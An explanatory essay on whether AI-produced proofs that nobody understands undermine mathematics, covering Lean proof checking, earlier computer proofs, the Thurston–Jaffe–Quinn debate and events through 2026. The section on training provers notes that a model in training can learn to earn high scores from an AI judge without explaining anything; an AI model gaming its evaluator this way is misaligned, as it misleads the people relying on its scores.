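# Do AI proofs that nobody understands undermine the purpose of mathematics?

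## What does it mean to check a proof without understanding it?

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from axioms, which are agreed starting points, and from results that have already been proved. For most of the history of mathematics, people found proofs and other people checked them by reading, and both usually learned something about why the statement was true. Two developments now make it possible to find and check a proof without anyone learning this. Software called a proof assistant can check an argument step by step with no human reader, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems can find arguments, including proofs of famous open problems. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. The proof consists of 175,187 machine-written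 files and came with no paper.

Mathematicians disagree about the value of proofs that nobody understands. Some think mathematics exists to produce human understanding, so these proofs don't serve its purpose. Others reply that a true theorem is progress however it was proved, because people can build on it. Both positions depend on what the software does.

### Informal and formal proof

An informal proof is ordinary mathematical prose written to convince trained readers. It leaves out whatever the author expects them to supply, sometimes with a phrase such as "by standard arguments". Mistakes are common, but most are fixable. In *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), Klowden and the Fields medallist Terence Tao describe how experienced readers judge a proof partly by its "smell" before they check any line. These readers consider whether it has a strategy, which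 steps are crucial, and which are routine. So people who read an informal proof check it and learn from it at the same time.

A formal proof is a finite list of sentences in an exact logical language. Each sentence is an axiom or an assumption, or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule. A program can check the proof because the reader doesn't have to fill in any steps. Klowden and Tao estimate that translating an informal proof into a proof assistant's language, which is called formalisation, takes five to ten times as long as writing the original.

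### A small theorem in Lean

The first n odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The usual proof is by induction, which proves a claim for every whole number by proving the first case and then proving that each case implies the next. For n = 1, the sum is 1, which is 1². Suppose the first k odd numbers add up to k². The next odd number is 2k + 1, so the first k + 1 odd numbers add up to k² + 2k + 1, which equals (k + 1)². The formula therefore holds for 2, then for 3, and so on.

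Lean is the proof assistant that figures most in this debate. With its standard library, Mathlib, loaded, the same proof can look like this:

```
def oddSum : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => oddSum n + (2 * n + 1)

theorem oddSum_eq (n : Nat) : oddSum n = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [oddSum, ih]; ring
```

The first three lines define the sum. The line that begins with `theorem` is the statement, and everything after `by` is the proof. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the first case concerns an empty sum, and `rfl` proves it because both sides compute to 0. In the second case, `ih` is the assumption about k. The `rw` command uses it to reduce the goal to k² + (2k + 1) = (k + 1)², and `ring`, a routine for school algebra, proves this equation.

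These commands, called tactics, are instructions for constructing a proof rather than the proof itself. Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense in which "whole number" is a type, and a proof as an object of that type. Each tactic builds part of the object. The finished object, called a proof term, then goes to the kernel, a small core program that, according to Lean's reference manual, "does nothing other than check proof terms". For each inference, the kernel checks that the rule fits its inputs and that the result has the type the next step requires. Any theorem the proof uses must already be among the accepted results. If any check fails, the kernel rejects the whole object.

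Suppose someone changed n² in the statement to n² + 1. The step from k to k + 1 would still work, since k² + 1 + 2k + 1 equals (k + 1)² + 1. But the first case would require 0 = 1, so Lean would not accept the theorem.

Because the kernel is small, little code has to be trusted. Tactics are elaborate and sometimes generate incorrect proofs, as *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) notes, but a faulty tactic such as `ring` could only produce a proof object that the kernel rejects. Other programmers can also write their own kernels and use them to check the same proof. The guide *What is the kernel?* says that writing one takes more than an afternoon but is within reach of a dedicated amateur. The kernel's acceptance establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to judge the statement's fidelity, meaning whether it expresses what mathematicians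 meant by the original question.

A person can also check a proof without understanding it. In *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) compiled Alpöge's archive on a 20-core machine at an engineering school in Geneva, and the build finished without an error after 52 hours. Schiller then confirmed that the final theorem is Mathlib's own statement of the Riemann hypothesis and that it rests only on Lean's three standard axioms. Schiller disclaims any understanding of the mathematics in between, but the audit did not require it.

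### Why the odd numbers make squares

There is an older way to see the theorem, a picture that tradition attributes to Nicomachus of Gerasa, around 100 CE. Build a square out of L-shaped layers, here numbered in the order in which they go on:

```
4 4 4 4
3 3 3 4
2 2 3 4
1 2 3 4
```

The layers contain 1, 3, 5 and 7 cells. To enlarge a square of side k, one adds k cells along the top, k down the side and one in the corner, which makes 2k + 1, the next odd number. Nobody who has seen this needs to memorise the formula. One can also ask whether the same method works for cubes. A layer over three faces of a cube of side k takes 3k² + 3k + 1 small cubes, so 1 + 7 + 19 should equal 3³, or 27, and it does. In this debate, understanding means grasping a proof well enough to explain why the theorem holds, adapt the method and ask new questions.

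Philosophers disagree about whether the induction explains the theorem or, unlike the picture, only proves it. *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory* (Lange, 2009) compares a proof that starts at 1 and works upwards with an equally valid proof that starts at 5 and works both upwards and downwards. If the first proof explained the theorem, the case n = 1 would help to explain the case n = 5. By parity, if the second did, the case n = 5 would help to explain the case n = 1. Lange argues that explanations cannot run in a circle and that the two proofs differ only in their starting point, so neither explains the theorem. He concedes that someone who thinks the number 1 is more basic than the others can escape this argument. The philosopher J. R. Brown, whom Lange quotes, thought the induction for this same theorem was probably more explanatory than the diagram.

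Sangwin and Tanswell's *Developing new picture proofs* gives what looks like the best reason for not drawing the line too sharply: the induction step and the picture use the same observation, that neighbouring squares differ by an odd number. An alert reader can find the L-shaped layer in k² + 2k + 1. In the Lean version, though, the single word `ring` proves that line. The kernel would accept the proof whether it showed the idea, hid it or took a much stranger route.

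### The checker's verdict as a training signal

A quick, reliable verdict can also be used to train an AI system to find proofs. A language model, a program that has learned to continue text, receives a formal statement and proposes a tactic. Lean runs the tactic and returns either the goals that remain or an error. The model then proposes another tactic, while a search program keeps track of which approaches are still open. An attempt succeeds if it ends in a proof that Lean accepts, and otherwise it fails. Training then adjusts the model to make choices like those in the successful attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats with other statements. This method is called reinforcement learning.

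No person has to mark the answers, so the cycle can run millions of times. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, gives three reasons why mathematical problem-solving has suited machine learning so well: proofs can be checked objectively, they need no physical experiments, and a large, high-quality literature is available in digital form. Some systems don't learn from a proof assistant. Many general-purpose models write informal proofs, which a checker verifies only afterwards, if at all.

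A model rewarded only for proofs that Lean accepts gains nothing by making them clear. Schiller gives a toy proof that establishes that "true" is true and that 2 = 2 before taking the one step it needs, and Lean accepts it. A model that wrote this padded proof would score as well as one that wrote the clean version. Limits on computing time may favour shorter attempts, but a short proof can still be unclear, as `ring` shows. Klowden and Tao warn of "odorless" proofs from systems trained on formal correctness alone. Their example is the set of solutions that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof produced for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which were formally correct but contained numerous redundant or inexplicable steps.

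Developers could try to fix this by rewarding clarity as well, but there is no equivalent of a kernel for checking clarity. They would need human judges, who are slow, or another AI model, and a system in training can learn to earn high scores from an AI judge without explaining anything.

### Generation, verification, digestion

In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a keynote at Stanford in early May 2026, Tao divided solving a problem into three stages. Generation is finding a complete proof. Verification is making sure that it has no errors. Digestion is everything that turns it into shared knowledge: extracting the main ideas, connecting them to earlier work, seeing how one might have thought of the proof, and working out what to ask next. The distinction hardly mattered as long as people did all three and all three were hard, because someone who had spent months finding a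 proof had usually digested much of it along the way.

AI has sped up the generation and verification of proofs. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) cites the second round of First Proof, a test of ten research problems whose contributors knew the solutions but had never posted them online. Expert referees passed at least one AI solution on seven of the ten problems. The solutions came from models publicly available in late May and cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* (Panidapu) describes how Gauss, Math Inc.'s AI agent, formalised Maryna Viazovska's Fields Medal work on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, writing 200,000 lines of Lean in three weeks. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted in the same paper, adds that Gauss relied on Mathlib and on definitions that people had already set up, so the three weeks do not include all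 the human labour.

Tao told the Stanford audience that digestion "has not budged", which is a judgement rather than a measurement. As evidence, the talk cited a website that collects Paul Erdős's open problems, where the list of AI contributions awaiting assessment had grown from one or two to 20. That is still a short list, and some of the proofs on it were waiting to be verified, not just digested. Tao's August essay has five stages, because it splits the last one into exposition, acceptance by other mathematicians, and "canonicalization", the slow process by which a result gets its right proof and enters the textbooks. Tao expects AI to become considerably better at exposition. On this account, acceptance and canonicalisation stay slow because they consist of people changing how they work.

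### Four conditions of a proof

"Nobody understands this proof" can describe at least four situations, and they call for different remedies.

Nobody may understand a proof because nobody has read it. Tao quotes a typical message from the Erdős site by someone who used GPT-5 to get a result, ran several AI checks on the draft and had no time to verify the details. Such a proof might be only ten pages long and easy for the right specialist to understand in an afternoon.

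People may also have read a proof and agreed with every line, yet still be unable to say what makes it work. Human mathematics has always had such proofs. Szemerédi's theorem guarantees evenly spaced runs of any length in every sufficiently dense set of whole numbers. Its first proof was complicated and opaque, and mathematicians later celebrated more illuminating proofs even though they established nothing new. Tao recalls struggling through Jean Bourgain's papers as a frustrated young man before he came to understand Bourgain's way of thinking. More reading helps, but often someone has to find a better proof.

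An unreadable proof is too long or too tangled for anyone to follow in a lifetime. Schiller counted 1,246,092 other theorems that the final theorem in the Riemann archive draws on, directly or indirectly. Reading them at five minutes each, eight hours a day, would take more than 35 years. That figure overstates the task, because it includes ordinary library results that mathematicians already know. A theorem with an unreadable proof may also still be understandable, since somebody may yet extract a short argument from the very long file or find a different one.

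Finally, a few people may understand a proof while the rest of their field does not. Two specialists might be able to lecture on it and answer questions, which is the test Tao proposes for a finished solution, while everyone else in the area cites the theorem without knowing how the proof works. Mathematicians commonly used theorems this way long before AI. Tao worries that there could be ten or a hundred results as important as Szemerédi's theorem for every Timothy Gowers or Ronald Graham able to digest them.

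## What did earlier computer proofs and disputes settle?

Mathematicians worried about proof without understanding before electronic computers existed. In 1902 Henri Poincaré reviewed David Hilbert's new axioms for geometry and imagined handing them to a "reasoning machine". He had in mind a real device, the logical piano that the economist William Stanley Jevons built in 1869. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) describes how it worked. A panel showed the sixteen possible combinations of four terms, each of which could hold or fail. The user entered premises on 21 keys, and the combinations that the premises ruled out disappeared from the panel.

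Poincaré thought such a machine would be "deadly" for teaching and "desiccating" for research, but he valued it as a test of whether Hilbert had written down every assumption in geometry. Because a machine has no intuition, it could derive all of geometry only if none were missing. Three years earlier, Poincaré had written that to understand a theory, one must know the reasons for taking a route as well as that nothing blocks it.

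### The four colour theorem

The four colour theorem is the result that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat sheet so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Francis Guthrie conjectured this in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976, using a computer for part of the work.

Their strategy is easiest to see in the proof of a weaker theorem, that six colours are enough for any map. Suppose some maps need more than six, and take one with as few countries as possible. A short counting argument shows that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. If we leave that country blank, the rest is a smaller map, so six colours are enough for it. The blank country's neighbours use at most five of them, which leaves at least one for the blank country. The whole map therefore needs no more than six colours, which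 contradicts the assumption.

This proof needs a list of patterns such that every map contains at least one of them, and an argument that no smallest counterexample can contain any pattern on the list. For six colours the list has one entry, a country with at most five neighbours. With four colours that entry fails, because five neighbours may use up all four colours. Appel and Haken needed much larger patterns. They announced a list of 1,936 and eventually cut it to 1,482. They devised the strategy and argued, largely by hand, that every map contains a pattern from the list. The computer then ruled out the patterns one at a time, which took about 1,200 hours. By Appel and Haken's own account, a reader faced 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages with almost 2,500 diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche. Haken told the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1978 that the computer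 could also have printed the full proof, on perhaps 30,000 pages, but suggested that nobody wanted to see it.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised the best-known objection in 1979, in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance". He held that a proof must be convincing to a rational person, surveyable (mathematicians can go through it and check it) and formalisable (it rests only on logical relations, so someone could in principle write it in a formal language). The Appel–Haken proof convinced people, but nobody could survey it. A computer run is a physical event that a bug or hardware fault can spoil, so Tymoczko described the computer's part as a gap filled by an experiment. In his view, accepting the theorem meant changing the meaning of "proof". He asked what mathematicians would do if a supercomputer reported a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic, with a proof too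 long and complex for anyone to follow. They might well doubt the computer before arithmetic.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. Students fail to follow plenty of proofs, and nobody concludes that these aren't proofs. Others pointed out that splitting a problem into cases is an accepted method, and that this proof just has a great many cases. Another suggestion was to divide the checking among many readers, much as specialists did with the classification of finite simple groups.

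Haken had also told the congress that the computer wasn't strictly necessary, though checking one of the largest patterns by hand would take about 3,000 hours and be less reliable. Gamburd infers that a patient person could have verified the whole proof, but this seems too optimistic. At 3,000 hours for each of 1,482 patterns, the work would take more than 2,000 working years. Smaller patterns take less time, but checking them all would still require a large organisation rather than a single reader.

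Mathematicians now regard the theorem as proved. In the 1990s a team of four found a simpler proof, with 633 patterns, that still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq, which covered the computer's calculations as well as the human argument. This largely dealt with Tymoczko's worry about bugs, since a small kernel had now checked the whole proof. But it didn't help people who had wanted something other than certainty. In 1985 an interviewer had asked the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota whether a computer had settled the conjecture, and he answered, "Not really. What we want is a rational proof." Rota thought that people solve problems in order to be led to new ideas, and a kernel's check doesn't supply any.

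### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with the help of a student, Samuel Ferguson. Hales reduced the question about infinitely many balls to a finite list of ways balls can cluster around one of them, then used computers to show that no cluster on the list could lead to a denser packing.

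The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published the human part of the argument anyway. Hales was dissatisfied and had by then started Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof, which a large team finished in 2014. Hales told *New Scientist* that the technology "cuts the mathematical referees out of the verification process".

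Expert readers tried to settle whether Hales's proof was correct but fell short, and software then settled it. That is good evidence that computer checking can establish truth. The mathematician Michael Harris, whom Gamburd quotes, remarks that nobody claimed the formalisation had made anyone wiser. This may be a little unfair to Flyspeck, because Hales reorganised the whole proof for it and published the new version as a book for human readers. But he did that work himself, and he had understood the strategy before refereeing began.

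### McCune's thirty lines

A result that William McCune published in 1993 shows that the length of a computer proof is separate from whether people understand it, although the two cases above could suggest that people fail to understand computer proofs because they are long.

A group is a collection of things with a rule for combining any two of them and an inverse for each, such as the whole numbers, positive and negative, under addition. The usual definition has several axioms. Bracketing must make no difference, some member must leave the others unchanged, and each member's inverse must cancel it. McCune used Otter, a theorem-proving program from Argonne National Laboratory, to prove that a single equation can replace them all. Venkatesh (2025), in *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines*, prints the equation and the beginning of the proof. The first two lines are:

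```
x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u
x · ((((y · y⁻¹) · (z · u)⁻¹) · (v · v⁻¹)) · (z · x))⁻¹ = u
```

The first line is the axiom, and it is easy to check that every group obeys it. In a group, z · z⁻¹ cancels and (u · y)⁻¹ equals y⁻¹ · u⁻¹, so the expression inside the outer inverse simplifies to u⁻¹ · x. Its inverse is x⁻¹ · u, and multiplying by x leaves u. The converse, that anything obeying the axiom must be a group, is hard to prove. Otter's proof of it takes about thirty lines, and Venkatesh invites readers to work out how each line follows from the one before.

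The second line comes from substituting one instance of the axiom into another. Let A stand for ((y · y⁻¹) · (z · u)⁻¹) · (v · v⁻¹). Replacing x by v · v⁻¹, y by u, z by y and u by z in the axiom, all at once, gives (v · v⁻¹) · (u · A)⁻¹ = z. Replacing y by A and z by v in the original axiom gives an equation whose left side contains (v · v⁻¹) · (u · A)⁻¹. Swapping that expression for z gives the second line.

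A reader can check all of this by hand and still not know why anyone would want the second line. Breaking down the other steps in the same way doesn't help much either, because, as Venkatesh notes, the proof then becomes unmanageably long. The steps are this large by design. John Robinson, whose 1965 work shaped the Argonne software, observed that logicians had traditionally kept each step small enough for a person to grasp in one act of thought. He saw little need for that limit when a machine carries out the steps.

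In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that if every positive whole number is coloured red or blue, some three numbers with a² + b² = c² must all have the same colour. This can be avoided for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for those from 1 to 7,825. The proof file took up almost 200 terabytes, and nobody has read it. Its strategy is simple, though. It divides the possible colourings into cases and has a program rule out each one. This doesn't explain why the colouring first fails at 7,825 rather than at some other number, so people understand how the proof works better than why the result is true.

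### Insight without proof

The most influential statement of what mathematics is for came out of a dispute over the opposite problem, mathematicians who had insight but not complete proofs. Jaffe and Quinn warned about this in *Theoretical mathematics* in 1993. Theoretical physicists had begun to produce striking mathematical claims by intuitive reasoning, and some mathematicians were following their example. Jaffe and Quinn argued that proof, like experiment in the natural sciences, makes claims reliable, and that the search for a proof often leads to new insights.

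Jaffe and Quinn thought speculation could harm a field because of how mathematicians assign credit. Someone with a brilliant idea and an incomplete argument announces a theorem and gets the credit. Other people would get little credit for filling in the details, so nobody does it, and nobody knows which parts are safe to build on. Jaffe and Quinn call the result a dead area. They proposed that mathematicians label speculative results "conjecture" instead of "theorem", and that a large share of the credit go to whoever supplies the proof.

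One of Jaffe and Quinn's examples was William Thurston, a Fields medallist who had transformed the study of three-dimensional spaces. Thurston had conjectured that every such space can be cut into pieces with standard geometries, and said he had proved this for a large class called Haken manifolds. They described the theorem as "a grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints" and said it had become a roadblock for many researchers. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote Thurston's reply often forget that he was defending his own mathematics.

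### Thurston's two fields

Thurston begins his 1994 reply, *On proof and progress in mathematics*, by replacing the question "How do mathematicians prove theorems?" with "How do mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics?" He thought the first question rested on two hidden assumptions, that there is one objective and settled practice of proof, and that progress consists of proving theorems.

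Thurston thought the controversy over the four colour theorem had little to do with doubts about whether it was true. In his view, people knew it was true and still wanted to understand it. He compared this to someone printing out the first 10,000 primes and then realising that they wanted something else. His account is too simple, since Tymoczko's objection was partly about reliability, and the referees of the Kepler proof spent years mostly checking whether it was correct. But it explains why some of the dissatisfaction remained after the doubts had faded.

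Thurston also described what a formal proof leaves out. One can think of a derivative as the slope of a curve, a speed, the best straight-line approximation near a point, or what a curve looks like under a microscope of ever higher power. He said he had absorbed each of these separately and then worked to reconcile them. The differences between these pictures start to vanish once somebody turns them into precise definitions, but the picture a person has in mind can matter a great deal when they are choosing what to try next.

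Thurston still wanted mathematicians to take more care over their proofs, and he called formalising mathematics by computer a very worthwhile project. In 1994 he considered formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant", but he expected interactive software to change this before long. He thought mathematics was reliable because people think critically about ideas, not because they formally check arguments.

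His strongest evidence was his own career. As a young mathematician he worked on foliations, which divide a space into layers, roughly like the pages of a book. He quickly proved several major theorems, including one that identifies exactly which spaces have a foliation. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field. Mathematicians told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field, and they advised students to stay away. Yet many interesting and probably approachable questions remained.

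Thurston offered two explanations. He had written his papers in a conventional, forbidding style that relied on background few readers shared, so newcomers found the key proofs very hard to learn. He had also assumed that other mathematicians wanted a stock of powerful theorems to apply, but he came to think that they wanted to understand things for themselves and needed credit for theorems of their own.

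Thurston took a different approach to three-dimensional spaces. He mailed course notes to about 1,200 people, explained his ways of thinking, and left some theorems he could prove unpublished. Other people found their own proofs, and the field flourished. He concluded that mathematicians had needed to learn how he thought more than they needed his proof. He also predicted that a proof of the general conjecture would not come from extending his own. Grigori Perelman proved the conjecture in 2002 and 2003 using quite different methods.

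This is one man's memory of two episodes, and we can't know how either would have gone with a different style of publication. Still, the foliations story does not fit well with Jaffe and Quinn's view that unfinished proofs create dead areas. Thurston had published at least his most important theorems there in what he called respectable papers, and people left anyway. Both sides agreed on the role of credit. If a single source takes most of the available theorems, others have less reason to enter the field, whether or not the proofs are complete. Thurston wrote that in his later work he had hoped to avoid two outcomes, keeping his discoveries to himself or presenting "an unassailable and hard-to-learn theory with no practitioners to keep it alive". A correct AI proof that nobody studies would come close to the second outcome.

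Jaffe and Quinn's *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* praised Thurston's essay and granted that it had found real weaknesses in how mathematicians teach and communicate, but complained that it steered away from honest labelling and from getting proofs into the written record. Thurston had conceded part of this himself, acknowledging that people sometimes want an accepted theorem only to quote and rely on it. A dependable record is enough for that purpose.

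### Proofs, theorems and consensus

The philosopher Yehuda Rav went further than Thurston in a 1999 article, "Why Do We Prove Theorems?" Rav imagined a computer that could instantly determine whether any mathematical statement was true, and argued that it would be a disaster for mathematics. Attempts to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, led to methods that number theorists use on many other problems. Nobody would have needed to develop those methods if the computer had existed. Rav held that mathematical knowledge lies in proofs, with their methods and concepts, and that a theorem is more like a headline summarizing its proof.

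Rav's oracle gives only verdicts, whereas a current AI system that writes 100,000 lines of Lean has produced a complete proof. Rav's argument is a reason to welcome that proof if people can get new methods from it. Otherwise, they gain little over the oracle except more certainty. His claim that proofs matter more than theorems therefore doesn't settle whether AI proofs are valuable.

In a 2022 essay on automation, Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, imagined a machine called Alephzero. *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* recounts that the machine begins by teaching itself high school and college mathematics. In his essay, which Gamburd quotes, Venkatesh defined a proof as "an argument compelling consensus". On this definition, proofs differ from other scholarly writing because they should bring about uniform agreement on their validity without anyone having to replicate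 the work.

By that standard, the formal version of Hales's proof did better than the original, on which the referees could not reach full agreement. Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture shows that a human argument can also fall short. It has not compelled consensus, and according to *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023), only a handful of people can verify or understand it. So the definition doesn't favour people over machines, but it leaves open whether a file that nobody reads is an argument at all. Readers accept an ordinary proof because its reasoning convinces them, while people who accept an unread formal proof rely on the software that checked it. They also agree only that the theorem is true, and still have to work out among themselves whether it is interesting and what to do with it next.

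### Who knew the strategy

Appel and Haken, Hales, and the team with the 200-terabyte file all planned their proofs themselves and gave the computer the work that was too long for them. Appel and Haken could explain their list of patterns and what the computer had to do with each one. Hales could explain how he had made the packing problem finite, and the team with the 200-terabyte file could explain how they had divided up the cases. Gamburd describes the history of computer proof as a series of steps in which the machine does more each time and a human still understands why the theorem is true. This claim works better for the strategy than for the whole proof. It overstates how much people understood, since Appel and Haken could not say why all 1,482 patterns turned out as they did.

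McCune's proof is the exception, because people chose the question and wrote Otter's search rules, but no one planned its thirty lines. This caused little alarm, perhaps because few people were waiting to build on a single-axiom definition of a group. Venkatesh says he could never use it in his course.

AI systems can now do the same for theorems that many people do want to build on. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and Gamburd wrote that a machine had assembled the proof's strategy from earlier human work. Mathematicians could ask Haken about the plan of the four colour proof, but there may be nobody to ask about a proof like OpenAI's until someone has worked out its plan from the text.

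## How has the debate changed since 2025?

At the start of 2025, mathematicians had little reason to worry about working out the plan of a machine's proof, because no AI system could yet write research proofs from start to finish. People mostly asked whether one ever would, and whether anyone could trust what it wrote. By the middle of 2026, they were arguing about credit and about reviewers who couldn't keep up. After September 2026, the main question was what mathematics is for, which a few people had been asking all along.

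### Could AI do research?

Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (30 April 2025) is a good record of opinion at the time. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal had until recently doubted that AI would soon matter much for proving theorems, but he now said that AI systems "absolutely blow apart where I thought the limitations were". He thought most of his colleagues were ignoring these systems. Researchers expected to hand the tedious parts of proofs to AI within a few years, but they disagreed about whether it would ever prove the most important conjectures.

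Mathematicians also disagreed about what would be left for people to do. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University found it hard to imagine anyone but humans guiding the subject. Mark Kisin of Harvard thought that in anywhere from 10 to 100 years, mathematicians might come to resemble the members of an English department, who mostly study literature rather than write it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had noticed, while working with AI, that much of his research consisted of combining known facts in standard ways, which a machine might also do. He expected research mathematics as people then practised it to end, but he thought there would still be mathematicians. He said that if a language model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and explain the proof to him, he would happily learn it.

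Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* cites an older reason for calm. In a 2014 book, Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that computers had been taking over parts of mathematics for decades without putting mathematicians out of work. If machines took over more of what counted as research, he expected mathematicians to relabel it "computation" and move on. He made an exception for machines that completely surpassed human mental powers and ended civilisation.

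Terence Tao was among the optimists. He told Scientific American in an earlier interview, *AI Will Become Mathematicians' 'Co-Pilot'*, that mathematical collaborations rarely had more than five members, because people who have never met must check each other's work line by line. In autumn 2024 he started one in which more than 50 people, many of them amateurs, worked on 22 million questions about which simple algebraic laws imply which others. They settled nearly all of them, some with AI and some by hand. Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI might one day roughly survey millions of problems, so that people could decide where to concentrate.

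In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Those problems have known answers, so solving them was little evidence that the models could do research. But Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the tipping point to that summer, because mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began to try them.

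### "Truth Without Comprehension"

Two months later, *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) predicted that the size and opacity of computer proofs would cause a "Fourth Mathematical Crisis". Yu and Jia attributed the first three to the discovery of irrational numbers, the paradoxes of infinitely small quantities, and Gödel's proof that formal systems have limits. They asked how people could trust an exhaustive search that nobody can inspect or usefully sample, what would count as understanding a proof that takes more than a lifetime to read, and how anyone could rely on checking software too complex to audit.

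Almost all their examples of huge proofs came from projects people had planned, such as the proof of the four colour theorem and the 200-terabyte proof about colouring whole numbers. In September 2025, unreadable AI proofs of major theorems were still a forecast.

Yu and Jia proposed a rule called the Human Understandability meta-axiom. It is "meta" because it concerns proofs rather than numbers or sets. Each verifier, who may be a person or a program, has a budget β for time, memory or mental effort, and a tolerance δ for how far a simplified proof may depart in meaning from the original. Write Φ(P, c, d) for a version of the proof P that costs at most c to check and departs from P by at most d. The rule is then:

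```
For every verifier a and every proof P,
there are c ≤ β(a) and d ≤ δ(a)
such that a accepts Φ(P, c, d).
```

A person might read a summary of the central contradiction in the 200-terabyte proof and leave the billions of small steps to machines. A short code called a cryptographic hash would replace each omitted part, so anyone could detect later changes to that part.

The rule is weaker than its name suggests. A hash can show that nobody has altered the missing steps, but not why they work. And a verifier with a large enough tolerance could accept a one-line summary of anything. Yu and Jia acknowledge that there is no standard measure of how much meaning a summary loses, and without one the tolerance isn't well defined. They also concede that some proofs may have no summary that is both short and faithful enough. If so, people would be able to understand only part of mathematics.

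### Credit and overloaded reviewers

Also in September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists from ten countries met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, the Netherlands. Sixteen people then spent eight months turning their concerns into a public statement. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology convened the group, whose members included the mathematicians Bryna Kra and Michael Harris and the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame. Ochigame later said he had never known so much debate over such a short text.

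In 2026, AI became a practical problem for mathematicians. Nature (2026) reported that Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics and had not yet been to university, used ChatGPT in April to solve one of Paul Erdős's problems with a strategy that surprised specialists. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim in geometry.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, written by a working group and released on 2 June 2026, lists five threats, including unreliable proofs that look correct, missing credit for the human work that AI draws on, and companies that announce results by press release. It warns that people might permanently lose some of their broader understanding of the field, but this is one concern among many.

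The complaints reported in Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* were practical. Journal editors were receiving more AI proofs than they could vet. Portegies objected to secrecy, and the article gives the example of AlphaProof, whose methods Google DeepMind published in a peer-reviewed journal more than a year after announcing its Olympiad results. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the publishing committee of the International Mathematical Union (IMU), thought AI could be very useful when used responsibly, but said this benefit was "getting small compared to the huge mess around it".

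The IMU, the main international body for mathematics, endorsed the declaration. Its vice president, Ulrike Tillmann, wrote that mathematics "is, and should always remain, a profoundly human endeavour". The declaration's website listed 2,616 signatories in June. Agricola said the drafters had done the community "an immense favor" by giving it a starting point for discussion. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers responded with a blog post setting out his own position.

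### The congress in Philadelphia

The International Congress of Mathematicians, held every four years, met in Philadelphia in late July 2026. A few days before Tao's main lecture there, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known conjecture in algebra. The counterexample was short enough to fit in a social media post.

Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto received one of the four medals on 23 July. Quanta Magazine's profile from the same day, *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), reports that two years earlier he had let himself become obsessed with winning it. He gave up side projects he enjoyed for work more likely to impress the committee, and posted 11 papers in 2024 and 2025. By the time of the award, he expected AI to be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students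 because he feared they would be training for a career that might not exist.

Tsimerman had always enjoyed mathematics mainly for the problem solving. In May he wrote on X that if that disappeared from mathematics, many people like him "might not want to do it anymore". On the day of the award he announced that he was joining OpenAI. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reports that he considered AI safety the most important issue of our time. Ten days after winning, on the podcast TOE, he called the move a temporary departure from academia and said he was grieving even as he made it. He also explained his disagreements with the Leiden Declaration.

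In his lecture to the congress on 24 July, Tao said that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" (Howlett, 2026, *The summer AI ate math*). He advised mathematicians to step back and ask why they do mathematics. Only the previous spring, he had been describing how AI might help people survey problems.

Two days later, three mathematicians discussed that question in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026). Akshay Venkatesh doubted that proof was the central activity of mathematics. He thought of his own work as closer to storytelling, with proofs as part of the grammar. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, agreed and said that mathematicians had always valued understanding but had used other things as proxies for it.

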